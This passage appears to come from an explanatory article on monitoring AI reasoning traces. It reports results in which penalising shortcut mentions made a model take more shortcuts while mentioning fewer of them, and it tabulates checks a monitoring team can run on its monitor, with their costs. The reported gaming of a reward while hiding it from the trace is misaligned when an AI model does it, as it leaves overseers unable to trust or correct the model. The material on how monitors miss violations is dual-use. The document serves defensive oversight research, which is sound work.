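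Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving.

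In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, but it shows how a trace can become less useful as a record. If the share of violations with an open admission drops from 30% to 10% in the earlier invented example, an admission is still strong evidence of a violation, with a likelihood ratio of 100. But a trace without one now has a ratio of 0.9, so it is almost no evidence that the action was acceptable.

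The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost some of it. The method uses no feedback from monitors, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular one.

### Checks and their costs

A monitoring team could run several checks on its own monitor. The table lists them roughly from least to most work, assuming the team already has a set of actions that people have labeled as violations or acceptable.

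| Check | How to run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace help? | Run the monitor on each action with and without the trace and compare both error rates. | Two monitor calls per action |
| Does the expected answer drive the verdict? | Keep the trace, change the reference answer and see whether the verdict changes. | One or two more calls per action |
| Do justifications drive the verdict? | Have a model argue that each action was acceptable and that it wasn't, then show the monitor each argument. | Two new texts and two calls per action |
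| Is training hiding shortcuts? | Detect shortcuts without using the trace and track what share of them the trace mentions. | Separate tests for shortcuts, repeated during training |
| Do traces leave out important influences? | Remove a suspected influence, generate many new traces and measure the change in behavior. | Thousands of traces per case |

The first check takes little computing. Howe and Carroll's monitoring runs each took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). The last check takes far more, and Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU hours for all their experiments.

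If the team doesn't have labeled actions, collecting them will probably take more work than running the first check. The team needs about 150 known violations for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share flagged, assuming that the trace changes the verdict on a fifth of them. For the same chance of detecting a fall in false alarms from 5% to 2%, it needs about 430 acceptable actions, assuming that the trace changes 5% of those verdicts. At ten minutes per action, labeling them all would take almost 100 hours. If real violations are rare, the team may have to create some, and these could be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

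Between these tests, another model can monitor the traces by rating how readable and complete they are, which takes fewer resources than running the tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt-based method for this but recommends against using the ratings as a training goal, since a model could learn to score well without being easier to monitor. The ratings also don't account for a model that deliberately behaves differently in different situations.

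The team should also audit actions that the monitor approved. Sending only suspicious cases to a larger model or a person won't catch a violation if the reasoning trace led the small monitor to approve it. Random checks can catch these violations, but they are inefficient when violations are rare. In the earlier example, the monitor that reads traces approves 9,732 actions, including 30 violations. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three of them, and a person who spent ten minutes on each action would need 167 hours to review the sample.
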